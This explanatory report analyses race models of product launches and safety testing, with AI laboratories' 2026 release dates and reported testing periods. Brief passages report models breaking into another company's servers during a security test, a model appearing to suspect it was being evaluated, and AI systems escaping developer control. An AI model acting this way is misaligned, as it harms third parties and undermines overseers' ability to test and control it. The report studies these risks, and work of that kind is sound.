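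This exact result requires identical firms and a prize that goes entirely to the winner. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when firms differ, the one less likely to publish its failures has an advantage, because it can learn from its rival while the rival has to worry about failures that haven't been published. When they add payments to the second firm and subsidies for publishing, more disclosure helps up to a point and then hurts. That point comes sooner when competition is more severe. A rule that requires more disclosure could therefore do the most good after something else has made losing the race less damaging.

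The calculation counts only the project's value to the firms. If a faulty product also injured bystanders, the firms' break-even point would not reflect that harm.

### When one release sets off others

A firm can also learn from a rival's release. *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information* (Murto and Välimäki, 2013) isolates this effect by modelling firms that do not compete. Each firm has private evidence about the best time to invest and can see when others invest. A firm that is ready to invest has reason to hesitate if no other firm has invested, since the others' evidence may be less favourable. With very many firms, almost all invest together, and too late. They still do better on average than if they ignored each other, because the first firms to invest give the rest useful information.

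Rivalry makes waiting riskier. *Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) studies players who each receive a private signal that the time is right to act. Because the signals arrive at different moments, no player knows how long the others have been waiting. An earlier version of the paper (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2006) gives the market for portable music players as an example. The Diamond Rio was an early leader but did not win wide acceptance. Apple's later iPod displaced it, and firms that followed Apple gained little.

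If firms cannot see each other act, each waits for a fixed time after its signal. The wait is shorter when there are more firms, when there are fewer good places to win, or when signals arrive closer together. If a public event gave every firm its signal at once, no firm would wait.

If players can see each other, they also wait at first, but once one moves, all the others act immediately. The first move proves that the right time has come and leaves one fewer place, so nobody gains by waiting longer.

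#### The experiment

Brunnermeier and Morgan tested these predictions on 192 students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students played 45 rounds in groups of six that changed every round. Each had to decide when to sell an asset whose price rose by 2 per cent about every half-second. At a random moment, the asset's true value stopped growing while its price kept rising. Each student then received a message, after a random delay, that the price was above the true value. The first three to sell got the price at which they sold, and the other three got only the true value.

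The experiment had three versions. In the baseline, messages arrived up to 90 periods late and students could not see each other's sales. In the compressed version, they arrived up to 50 periods late. In the observable version, messages again arrived up to 90 periods late, but students were told about every sale. The following averages come from the last 25 rounds, with the theory's predictions in brackets.

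| | Baseline | Compressed | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seller's wait after the message | 7.0 (23) | 4.0 (5) | 6.6 (14) |
| Gap between first and second sale | 23.5 (13) | 18.6 (7) | 4.2 (1) |
| Gap between second and third sale | 15.5 (13) | 8.7 (7) | 1.9 (1) |

Seeing one student sell made the others sell sooner, as predicted. The gap between the first and second sales was more than five times as long when students could not see sales. But visibility had no detectable effect on how long the first seller waited, although the theory predicted a shorter wait when sales were visible.

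The waits in the table probably understate how long students intended to wait, because a round ended before the more patient ones could sell. After correcting for this, the average planned wait was about 17 periods in the baseline and 11 in the compressed version. The theory also predicts a drop, but a larger one, from 23 periods to 5.

Some students also sold before receiving any message, especially when the price had been rising for a long time. They may have been taking their profit at a target price. Others sold by mistake, since moving the mouse over a box was enough to sell. A student who saw a sale therefore could not be sure that the seller had received a message, which may be why the reaction was not quite immediate.

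Whether a visible launch speeds up a rival depends on what the rival can still win. In the experiment, two good places remained after the first sale, and rivals would have lost them by waiting. In Qi's example, the first launch settles the market shares, so the other firm slows down and improves its product. A firm that sees a rival launch might reasonably rush if buyers are still choosing among several newcomers, and take its time if the most attractive buyers have already gone.

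### Announcements and leaks

Firms respond to what they believe about each other, so each has a reason to influence those beliefs. One option is to seem unready. In Qi's example, a firm whose rival believed it had no competitor could wait until just before 2.40 and earn 0.501, more than twice what it would earn in a race. Bobtcheff and Mariotti find a similar benefit from seeming not to have started yet. However, this reputation weakens over time, because the longer a race has been possible, the less likely a competitor is to have stayed out of it.

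A firm could instead claim to be almost ready. If its rival believed the firm would release at 0.38, the rival would stop racing and plan for 2.40. The firm would then prefer to keep developing past 0.38. But if launches are visible, the rival will notice that the firm has missed its date and can release immediately, so a false date helps only until it arrives. The lie would work for longer if the rival had already fixed its own date in response.

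A believable announcement of a late date has the opposite effect, because the rival learns how long it can wait and still release first.

A firm's claim to be ready is hard to believe when a false claim carries no penalty, because an unready firm has as much reason to make it as a ready one. A rival should give more weight to steps that would be expensive to reverse, such as buying factory time or taking deposits that the firm must refund if it is late. Unless the penalty for being late is larger than the gain from misleading the rival, a firm that knows it will miss the date may still announce it.

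The film study by Dürr and colleagues suggests that studios react to each other's announced dates, even though they know any date may change. It does not show how often a studio announces a date it never meant to keep, because a bluff and an honest plan that later changed look the same in a release schedule.

Firms can also aim announcements at buyers. The software industry calls products "vaporware" when firms announce them long before they are ready, or never release them. If such an announcement persuades some buyers to wait, it makes releasing first less valuable. In Qi's example, lowering the first-mover share from 70 to 60 per cent moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.72. The announcement could therefore give a rival more time to finish its product, while misleading buyers who waited for an announced product that never came.

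Leaks can speed up a race that secrecy had slowed. Suppose two firms start on the same day, neither knows about the other, and rivals' products arrive at a rate of 0.5. Each plans to develop its product for 1.33 units of time. If a leak at date 0.3 reveals that they started together, one of them will release at date 0.38. If the leak comes at date 1, both will release immediately, because each knows that the other is just as ready. News that a rival has run into trouble would slow the race, so a firm with a nearly finished product might want its rivals to hear about its delays.

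## How much safety testing the race leaves

A firm's testing time is its release date minus the earliest date at which it could have shipped the product. Suppose that in Qi's example a unit of time is a year and a product works well enough to ship at date 0.25. A firm with no rival releases at 2.40, so it has more than two years to find and repair faults. In the race, the first firm releases at 0.38, after about seven weeks of testing. If a deadline at date 1 moves the first release forward to 0.29, only about two weeks remain. The release moves by about five weeks, a small change for a two-year project, but the first firm loses more than two-thirds of its testing time.

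Suppose also that a product of quality q harms people outside the firm by (1 − q)², measured in the same units as the value of the market. The harm is about 0.47 for a product released at time 0.38, 0.56 at time 0.29 and 0.01 at time 2.40. The race shortens testing only for the first product released. The second firm releases at time 2.40, so its product does no more harm than a lone firm's would.

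### Two reasons for testing too little

A firm with no rival may still test too little, because it has no reason to delay a profitable product to protect other people from harm. If it does have a rival, it may also cut testing short for fear of losing the lead.

To compare the two reasons, make the harm ten times as large. A lone firm that had to pay for all of it would choose the date at which

e^(−0.1t)(q − 10(1 − q)²)

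is highest, which is ln(21), or 3.04. If two racing firms each had to pay for the harm from their own product, the follower would wait until 3.48 and earn 0.199. Leading would be worth the same at about 1.70, so the first release would come then.

| Date of first release | Firms ignore the harm | Firms pay for all of it |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 3.04 |
| Two firms racing | 0.38 | 1.70 |

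Making the firms compensate the people their products injure slows the race, because it makes a lead worth less. But the first product still reaches the market well before a firm with no rival would release it, even if that firm ignored the harm. In this example, removing the rival delays the release more than requiring compensation does, though the firm still releases earlier than it would if it also had to pay compensation.

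These figures rest on the strong assumption that quality and safety are one variable. A later release could be a better product without being safer. A firm could spend its extra months adding features, each of which could introduce faults. With AI systems, the extra work may make the product more capable and therefore more dangerous if it fails.

### Testing or launching

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models safety separately from quality. The product is either safe or unsafe from the start, and the firm does not know which. The firm can launch in the first of two periods, or test privately in the first and decide in the second whether to launch.

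A firm selling alone earns 1 per period from a safe product. The product is unsafe with probability λ, in which case it causes an accident as soon as the firm launches it. The accident costs the firm L in liability and costs society D, where D ≥ L. It also reveals the fault, so the firm withdraws the product and pays L only once. A safe product always passes the test, but an unsafe one fails only with probability β.

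If the two periods count equally, launching immediately is worth 2(1 − λ) − λL to a lone firm. Testing first is worth (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L, since the firm sells for one period and pays only for faults the test misses. The difference is

(1 − λ) − λL + λ(1 − β)L.

The first two terms are what the firm expects to make from a launch in the first period. The last term is the cost of second-period accidents caused by faults the test would miss. An early launch avoids that cost because the first customers' use of the product reveals with certainty whether it is safe.

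For example, suppose λ and β are both 0.6 and L is 1. Launching immediately is worth 0.20 to the firm and testing first is worth 0.16, so the firm launches. Now suppose consumers gain as much from a safe product as the firm does, and an accident costs society 3. Society would gain 0.08 if the firm tested first and lose 0.20 if it launched immediately, so the firm makes the wrong choice for society even without a rival.

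A firm that pays for only part of the damage can still make the right choice, because it also receives only part of the benefit. In this example the firm receives half the benefit, so it would make the same choice as society if it paid for half the damage, or 1.5. It would then lose 0.10 by launching and earn 0.04 by testing.

### Launching too early together

Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. If both firms launch in the same period, they share the market and any accident costs equally. If only one launches in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps a share k of the market in the second period, with k above ½. This advantage might come from user data that improves the product or from customers' switching costs.

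The two products may also have the same faults. AI companies often build on similar methods, so a problem in one system may well exist in another. Let ρ measure this correlation, from 0 for unrelated risks to 1 for identical ones. The probability that both products are safe is then

(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

The condition for a premature launch is simplest when the test is perfect. An early launch then reveals nothing that a period of testing would not, so its only benefit beyond first-period sales is a larger market share later. That benefit arises only if both products are safe, because a firm whose rival has an unsafe product gets the whole market anyway. Write E for (1 − λ) − λL and A for k − ½ times the probability that both are safe. An early launch gains a firm

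- E + A if its rival waits;
- ½E + A if its rival also launches early.

When E is negative, the firms earn most in total if both wait. But if A is larger than the loss −E, each firm does better by launching early whatever the other does. If A is between half the loss and the full loss, a firm does better by launching early only if it expects its rival to do the same. Both launching early and both waiting are then equilibria, and Choi and colleagues attribute the early launches to the fear of missing out. If A is less than half the loss, both wait.

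With λ at 0.55 and L at 1, E is −0.10. The outcomes are as follows.

| Share kept by an early launcher | Unrelated risks (ρ = 0) | Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | Identical (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Both wait | Both wait | Both wait |
| 70% | Both wait | Either | Either |
| 80% | Either | Either | Both launch early |
| 90% | Either | Both launch early | Both launch early |

If an early launcher keeps 80 per cent and the risks are identical, each firm earns 0.225 when both wait and 0.175 when both launch early. But a firm that launches early alone earns 0.26, and its rival earns 0.09. So both launch early, with a 55 per cent chance of releasing products whose faults one period of testing would have caught.

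Similar technology makes the race worse because it makes a lead more valuable. If the risks are unrelated, a firm with a safe product may have the second-period market to itself because its rival's product failed. But if the risks are identical, a safe product always faces a safe competitor, and the firm needs its lead to keep more than half the market.

Rivalry reduces testing further only if E is negative, which requires λ to be above 1/(1 + L). At a risk of 1 in 100, a firm's liability would have to be more than 99 times its profit in one period. If liability is lower, even two firms that could agree on a launch date would launch immediately. Any lost testing would then result from harm they don't pay for, and ending the race would not restore it.

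The fear of missing out also depends on how firms share losses. In the model, two firms that launch together each pay half of what a lone firm would, so an early launch costs less when the rival launches too. This split may be realistic for faults that injure individual customers, but it is less realistic for a large accident. A firm whose system disrupted a country's banks might owe the full amount even if it had only half the customers.

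### Waiting for the other to find out

Shared risks can also make firms wait longer than is good for them. If the risks are identical, the second firm can see whether the first firm's product is safe, then launch if it is and give up if it isn't, without any risk of an accident.

Suppose each product has a 65 per cent chance of being unsafe, the test catches 70 per cent of unsafe products, and an early launcher keeps only 60 per cent of the market. With L still at 1, the payoffs are as follows.

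| Launches in the first period | Payoff to a firm that launches | Payoff to a firm that waits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | – | 0.009 |
| One firm | −0.090 | 0.140 |
| Both firms | 0.025 | – |

Neither firm wants to launch first, since it would lose 0.090 while its rival gained 0.140. If one firm had already launched, the other would still not want to. Both therefore wait, although they would earn more if both launched, or if one launched and the other paid it to do so.

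In this example, an early launch is better for society only if an accident costs less than about 1.1 times what the firm and its customers gain from a safe product in one period. If the damage could be much larger, the firms' reluctance to go first protects the public. Choi and colleagues find more generally that when the two periods count equally and the potential damage is large enough, society does best if neither firm launches in the first period.

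In the model, the firms' typical failure changes as the product becomes more likely to be unsafe. At moderately high risk, firms may launch too early. At higher risk, each waits for the other even though launching would raise their joint profit. At very high risk, all firms wait because an early launch would be unprofitable even if they acted together.

### Why better tests may not help

Although a better test makes waiting more attractive, in the model it can fail to reduce premature launches and instead create a conflict between what the firms do and what would be best for both. In the next table, λ stays at 0.55 and L at 1, risks are partly shared (ρ = 0.5), and an early launcher keeps 60 per cent of the market.

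| Unsafe products caught by the test | Each firm's payoff if both launch early | Each firm's payoff if both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.237 | 0.209 | Both launch early |
| 93% | 0.237 | 0.249 | Either |
| 98% | 0.237 | 0.276 | Both wait |

At 85 per cent, the firms launch early, which is best for their own profits because they learn much more from a launch than they would from the test. At 93 per cent, both would earn more by waiting, but each still launches if it expects the other to. At 98 per cent, testing is good enough for a firm to wait whatever its rival does. The improvement from 85 to 93 per cent might therefore prevent no accidents, since firms that launch in the first period never use the test.

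If a lead is valuable enough, both firms launch early however good the safety test is, and each improvement in the test increases the profit they give up by not waiting.

### Harm that cannot be reversed

The analysis so far has assumed that an accident in the first period causes no further harm, because the firm can withdraw its product. But a company cannot recall an AI model once people have downloaded copies, and a system that has escaped its developer's control may be impossible to shut down.

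Choi and colleagues deal with this case only in a footnote, where they point out that an early launch then has no value as an experiment. Finding out that a product is unsafe does not help a firm that can no longer withdraw it. A firm that has to pay for the damage in both periods becomes more cautious. The lone firm that launched immediately in the earlier example would now test first, because it would lose 0.40 by launching immediately. Two racing firms with identical risks and an 80 per cent share for the early launcher would no longer launch early either.

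This extra caution depends on the firm's ability to pay. If the first accident bankrupts the firm, or the law caps its liability, other people bear the continuing damage. Irreversible harm could then make an early launch much worse for the public without making it any less attractive to the firm.

### The value of a month

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms choose between one period and the next. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what each extra month would be worth to AI laboratories under assumed risks. Its model covers the time between the first AI system that can automate machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories decides what fraction of its computing power to use for making its systems more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving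 customers.

A catastrophe, such as a loss of control over an AI system, would destroy the value of all three laboratories. More capable systems are more dangerous, but safety research reduces the danger at every later stage. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard H, which is the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. A value of 8 per cent means the month lowers H by 0.08. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

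At the speed of the race, an extra month lowers the hazard by 10.8 per cent because the laboratories learn more about safety, but raises it by 2.6 per cent because it prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. The net reduction is about 8.3 per cent (the figures are rounded). If the laboratories learned nothing from safety research, a delay would increase the hazard, because it would only prolong that exposure.

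#### Why a laboratory does not take the month

A laboratory gains 2.75 per cent for each month earlier it arrives. Of this, 0.25 per cent comes from earning its profits sooner, and 2.5 per cent comes from being more likely to win a commercial prize that makes up half the industry's value.

Hurrying also raises the risk of a catastrophe, but each laboratory counts only the threat to its own value, which is a third of what the three stand to lose. A racing laboratory will therefore accept a month of delay only if the added safety is worth more than 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. If one rule slowed all three equally, none would lose ground to the others, and the industry would gain from any month of delay whose added safety was worth more than 0.25 per cent.

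The same two reasons for lost testing apply here. Each cell in the next table shows how much a month must be worth before a laboratory will slow down, followed by the resulting probability of a catastrophe.

| | Counts a third of the loss | Counts all of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No prize for speed | 0.75% a month; 12% | 0.25% a month; 6% |
| Prize for speed | 8.3% a month; 75% | 2.75% a month; 33% |

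Counting only a third of the loss triples the value a month of testing must have to be worthwhile, whether or not there is a prize. The effect is modest without a prize, but with one, the reward for getting ahead also triples. Removing either the prize or the undercounting therefore reduces the risk substantially. The laboratories at the bottom left finish in 18 months, while those at the top right, which behave as they would under a common rule, take 69.

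Even the 69-month pace is best only for the laboratories. Gan leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what customers would gain from having better systems sooner. Including these losses and gains could make the best delay longer or shorter.

#### How far to trust the numbers

The 75 per cent is an input to the model. Both it and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the competition at the level that would make them choose to do so. The result shows how strong the competition would have to be to explain that behaviour, but it is not evidence that real laboratories behave that way.

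This does not require competition as strong as in Qi's example, where even a momentary lead is worth 40 per cent of the market. A laboratory a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning Gan's prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are level.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the value of a month in the race drops to 1.7 per cent. That is still about seven times what the industry would require under a common rule, which would reduce the probability of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. The difference has two causes, the prize and the uncounted losses. Averaged over the order in which the two are removed, the prize's contribution falls from 65 to 44 per cent, so the uncounted losses matter more.

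If the danger is below about 11.8 per cent, no level of competition makes the laboratories choose to spend half their computing power on capability research, because impatience and the uncounted losses alone would push them to spend more. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of only 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates aren't for a full-speed race, where the danger should be higher, but they leave real doubt about whether the main example is the right one. The fit also fails if the race would take less than about 13 months.

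Laboratories would also devote more of their computing power to capability research if they had more competitors. Two laboratories would each devote 11 per cent, three would devote 50 per cent, and four would devote the maximum the model allows. If only one of three laboratories slowed to the pace a common rule would set, the probability of a catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 57 per cent.

As in the model of Choi and colleagues, better safety work does not bring its full benefit. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the laboratories kept to the same speed, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But because the work would be less dangerous, they would speed up, and the probability would fall only to 66 per cent.

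### Evidence that haste lowers quality

All these models assume that a firm improves its product or learns something useful by waiting. The best direct evidence that competition cuts this time short comes from science. In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who compete to be first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The biologists deposit their results in a public database that records objective measures of quality, so Hill and Stein could compare hurried and slower work.

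The study found that the molecular structures with the greatest scientific potential attracted the most competition. Researchers finished these structures faster, but at lower quality. Quality might also have been lower because important molecules are harder to study. But the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, which suggests that the race was at least partly responsible.

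The comparison supports the claim that competition makes people rush and that rushing lowers quality. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a poorly resolved protein structure rarely injures anyone. A firm may protect its testing better than these scientists protected the quality of their work if it expects lawsuits or lost customers, or less well if its managers will have left before the faults appear.

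Drug approvals provide evidence about deadlines. Since the early 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for deciding on applications. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched shortly before those dates, and that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to run into safety problems later. As first published, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high, but withdrawals are rare and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

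FDA staff disputed the findings in a letter to the same journal, so the size of the effect deserves little weight. Reviewers might also take longest over the drugs they are least sure about. Those drugs would then reach the deadline more often and cause more safety problems after approval, even if no reviewer had rushed.

The study also concerns a regulator with no rival to beat, so it is evidence about how a deadline affects the last weeks of checking, not about the fear of being overtaken. A firm that has promised its investors a launch by the end of the year may be in a similar position to the regulator's reviewers, though the firm chose its deadline and can usually move it.

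### An experiment on falling behind

A laboratory experiment can change the risk while keeping the product the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

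The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, or half of it in a tie. But a winner, unlike a loser, risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk grew with the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the treatment.

As in Qi's example, a tiny lead can greatly increase a player's payoff here. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses the safe option. If the other player does the same, each earns 59. If the other player chooses the unsafe option once, that player wins the whole prize, and the chance of a setback is only 10 per cent even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent. That player's expected payoff is about 99.

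In a planned comparison, people chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent (Cohen's d = −0.03, or 3 per cent of a standard deviation). One reason may be that the first unsafe choice has little downside in either treatment. People's appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing the first results. Behaviour in that treatment differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports more unsafe choices at the higher risks, while the regression estimates and the discussion indicate fewer.

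The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest result is that players had roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times the odds of making an unsafe choice if their rival had made one in the previous round, depending on the specification.

The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is much weaker. When both players had chosen the safe option in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one specification (p = 0.048). In another, which left out the player's first choice in the race, the increase was about a quarter and was not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to do so again. A simpler regression that ignores the previous round's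 choices gives no sign that trailing players took more risks overall.

Position in the race is hard to separate from past behaviour, because a player gets ahead by making unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating their estimates as causal. An experiment that randomly gave some players a head start would be a better test.

The results suggest that a firm that sees its rival take a shortcut could take one too. But the players decided in seconds and risked only their own earnings. At a firm, engineers can object to an early launch, and product failures can injure people who had no part in the decision.

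AI systems have also played this game. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, found that models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices could respond quite differently to rivals and to their position in the race. Changing how the models had to answer could also change their choices, even though the rules stayed the same. Such simulations cannot yet replace experiments with people, let alone records of how firms used their testing time.

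## Release dates and testing periods at AI laboratories

AI laboratories announce launch times to the minute but say much less about how long they test their models. Launch dates can show whether rivals release models together more often than they would by chance. Information about testing periods comes mostly from press reports and from companies' staged releases of new models to customers.

### Launches that fell close together

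On Thursday 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI* reports that Anthropic released its model first and OpenAI followed within an hour. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*, reports a gap of minutes, and OODA Loop describes OpenAI's announcement as timed to coincide with Anthropic's.

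According to some reports, Anthropic launched 15 minutes earlier than planned to get ahead of OpenAI. If so, it probably knew when OpenAI planned to launch, and this was a very small instance of the undercutting in Fudenberg and Tirole's race. But launching 15 minutes earlier doesn't reduce testing. It would show that Anthropic wanted to be first in the news that day, but not that it cut development short.

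Anthropic and OpenAI again released models close together on 22 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI followed shortly afterwards with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (*Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, The Straits Times). The heads of both companies had called for slower AI development days before. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, points out that none of the three models was a major step up in capability.

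On 7 October, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model. The same day, OpenAI launched Intelligent UI, which lets ChatGPT answer with charts, forms and small tools. 吕 (2026) explains in *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* that OpenAI added this feature to GPT-6, which was already on sale. The date therefore counts as a shared launch only if a new feature counts as a release.

November had even more releases. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on the 12th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the 17th, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th.

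Qi's count of four launches in six days in November 2025 also doesn't quite match the exact dates. The software version tracker endoflife.date lists GPT-5.1 as released on 12 November, five days before Grok 4.1. But OpenAI also released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for programming, on the 19th. If that model is counted instead of GPT-5.1, four companies launched models between Monday the 17th and Monday the 24th, a span of six working days.

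### How much coincidence to expect

To compare these dates with chance, we define a release day as a day on which a company launched at least one new main text model that reached ordinary customers within a week. If a model stayed limited to selected customers for longer, we count the day of its general release instead. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and began giving ordinary customers access a day later, so we count 3 September. We exclude image and speech models, models reserved for approved customers, and new features.

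According to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, OpenAI released 14 main models in 2026 up to 18 November, and Anthropic released 12. OpenAI released its models on 10 separate days and Anthropic on 12.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February | 5: GPT-5.3-Codex | 5: Opus 4.6; 17: Sonnet 4.6 |
| March | 5: GPT-5.4; 17: GPT-5.4 mini | – |
| April | 23: GPT-5.5 | 16: Opus 4.7 |
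| May | – | 28: Opus 4.8 |
| June | – | 9: Fable 5; 30: Sonnet 5 |
| July | 9: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 24: Opus 5 |
| August | – | – |
| September | 3: GPT-6 Astra; 22: GPT-6 Sol and Luna; 29: GPT-6.1 Sol | 1: Fable 5.1; 22: Opus 5.5; 28: Sonnet 5.5 |
| October | 26: GPT-6.1 Terra | 7: Haiku 5.5 |
| November | 17: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 9: Fable 5.2 |

There were 230 weekdays in this period. If both companies had picked their days at random, the expected number of shared days would be

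10 × 12 / 230 = 0.52.

They actually shared two. Chance alone would produce two or more about 9 per cent of the time.

Companies don't pick weekdays at random, though. Nine of OpenAI's ten release days and eight of Anthropic's twelve were Tuesdays or Thursdays. If each company keeps its own mix of weekdays but the weeks are random, the expected number of shared release days rises to 0.80.

endoflife.date lists every model that OpenAI added to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Up to 18 November, OpenAI added models on 23 days, including speech, image and cybersecurity models.

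| Counting rule | Expected shared days | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Main text models, random weekdays | 0.52 | 9% |
| Main text models, each company's own mix of weekdays | 0.80 | 18% |
| Every OpenAI addition to the API, random weekdays | 1.20 | 34% |

None of these figures is small enough to rule out chance. Even the 9 per cent makes the evidence for strategy look stronger than it is, because people started asking about this pair of companies after noticing that they had launched on the same day. Releases have also become more frequent since September, and treating the months before and after 1 September separately raises the first expected number from 0.52 to 0.64.

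OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases show no sign of bunching within a week of each other. Five of OpenAI's ten release days had an Anthropic release within seven days before or after, and random dates would produce between four and five such days on average.

With more companies, clusters become easier to find. A given run of eight weekdays, the length of the November 2026 cluster, has a 3.5 per cent chance of containing launches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But a year has more than 200 such runs, many of them overlapping, so a few are likely to contain launches by all three.

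Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released models in the first week of September, according to The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026). This overlap is harder to attribute to luck, because at the year's average pace there is only about a 7 per cent chance that at least one calendar week up to mid-November would contain launches by all four.

The releases that week may have come close together partly because both companies had paused work for the same reason. OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during a security test in July, and Anthropic reported similar incidents. According to The Straits Times, both companies briefly paused work on new systems. Neither released a main model in August, and then Anthropic released one on 1 September and OpenAI on 3 September.

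The best evidence so far that the companies watch each other is how close together they launch on the same day. Two companies that each picked a random moment in an eight-hour working day would launch within an hour of each other only 23 per cent of the time. But if both usually announce in the middle of the morning, a short gap between same-day launches means little. Evidence that a company changed its planned hour, or better still its planned date, would be stronger than another short gap.

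### Time for testing

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that used to take months. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, released in March 2023, but some were to have less than a week for o3, a later model. OpenAI responded that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

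The number of days spent on testing is an imperfect measure of its thoroughness, because a week of automated testing may check more than a month of manual testing would. But some problems appear only after people have had time to explore. One tester told the *Financial Times* that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

The following table compares these periods with more recent ones. The first three rows cover testing before release, and the last two cover the time between launching to selected customers and to ordinary ones. During that time, a company can still learn about faults while few people are exposed to them.

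| Model | Time for testing or limited access | Nearby rival launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Six months | First Claude, same day | *Financial Times*, ScriptByAI |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week for safety tests | Google's developer conference, next day | *Washington Post* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Outside testing, length not stated | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, same day | Gulf News |
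| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a day of limited access | Claude Fable 5.1, two days earlier | 9to5Mac |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 13 days of limited access | Claude Fable 5.2, one day before general release | FORSMILE, TecAdmin |

A launch date can wrongly suggest that a laboratory hurried. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the date ScriptByAI (2026) gives for the first public Claude model from its rival Anthropic, but OpenAI had already given its testers half a year with GPT-4.

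According to Gulf News' *Rival AI labs roll out cheaper, faster models*, independent safety researchers tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic found that the model often seemed to suspect it was being evaluated, and acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Running the same tests for another month might not remove that uncertainty.

### OpenAI's "code red"

The clearest reported case of a company moving a launch because of a rival came in late 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent employees a memo declaring a "code red". Goldman (2025) describes the memo as a response to Gemini 3 and to growing competition from other laboratories.

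Altman called for a surge of work on ChatGPT and told employees to put off other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* relays a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date up to December 9. The model came out on December 11. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve it, according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

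Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). That is plausible for the model's development, since ten days is far too short to develop a model. But a company can change the launch date of a model it has been developing for months, so Simo's statement does not contradict the report about the date.

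Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared a code red several times before to make employees drop lower-priority work (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

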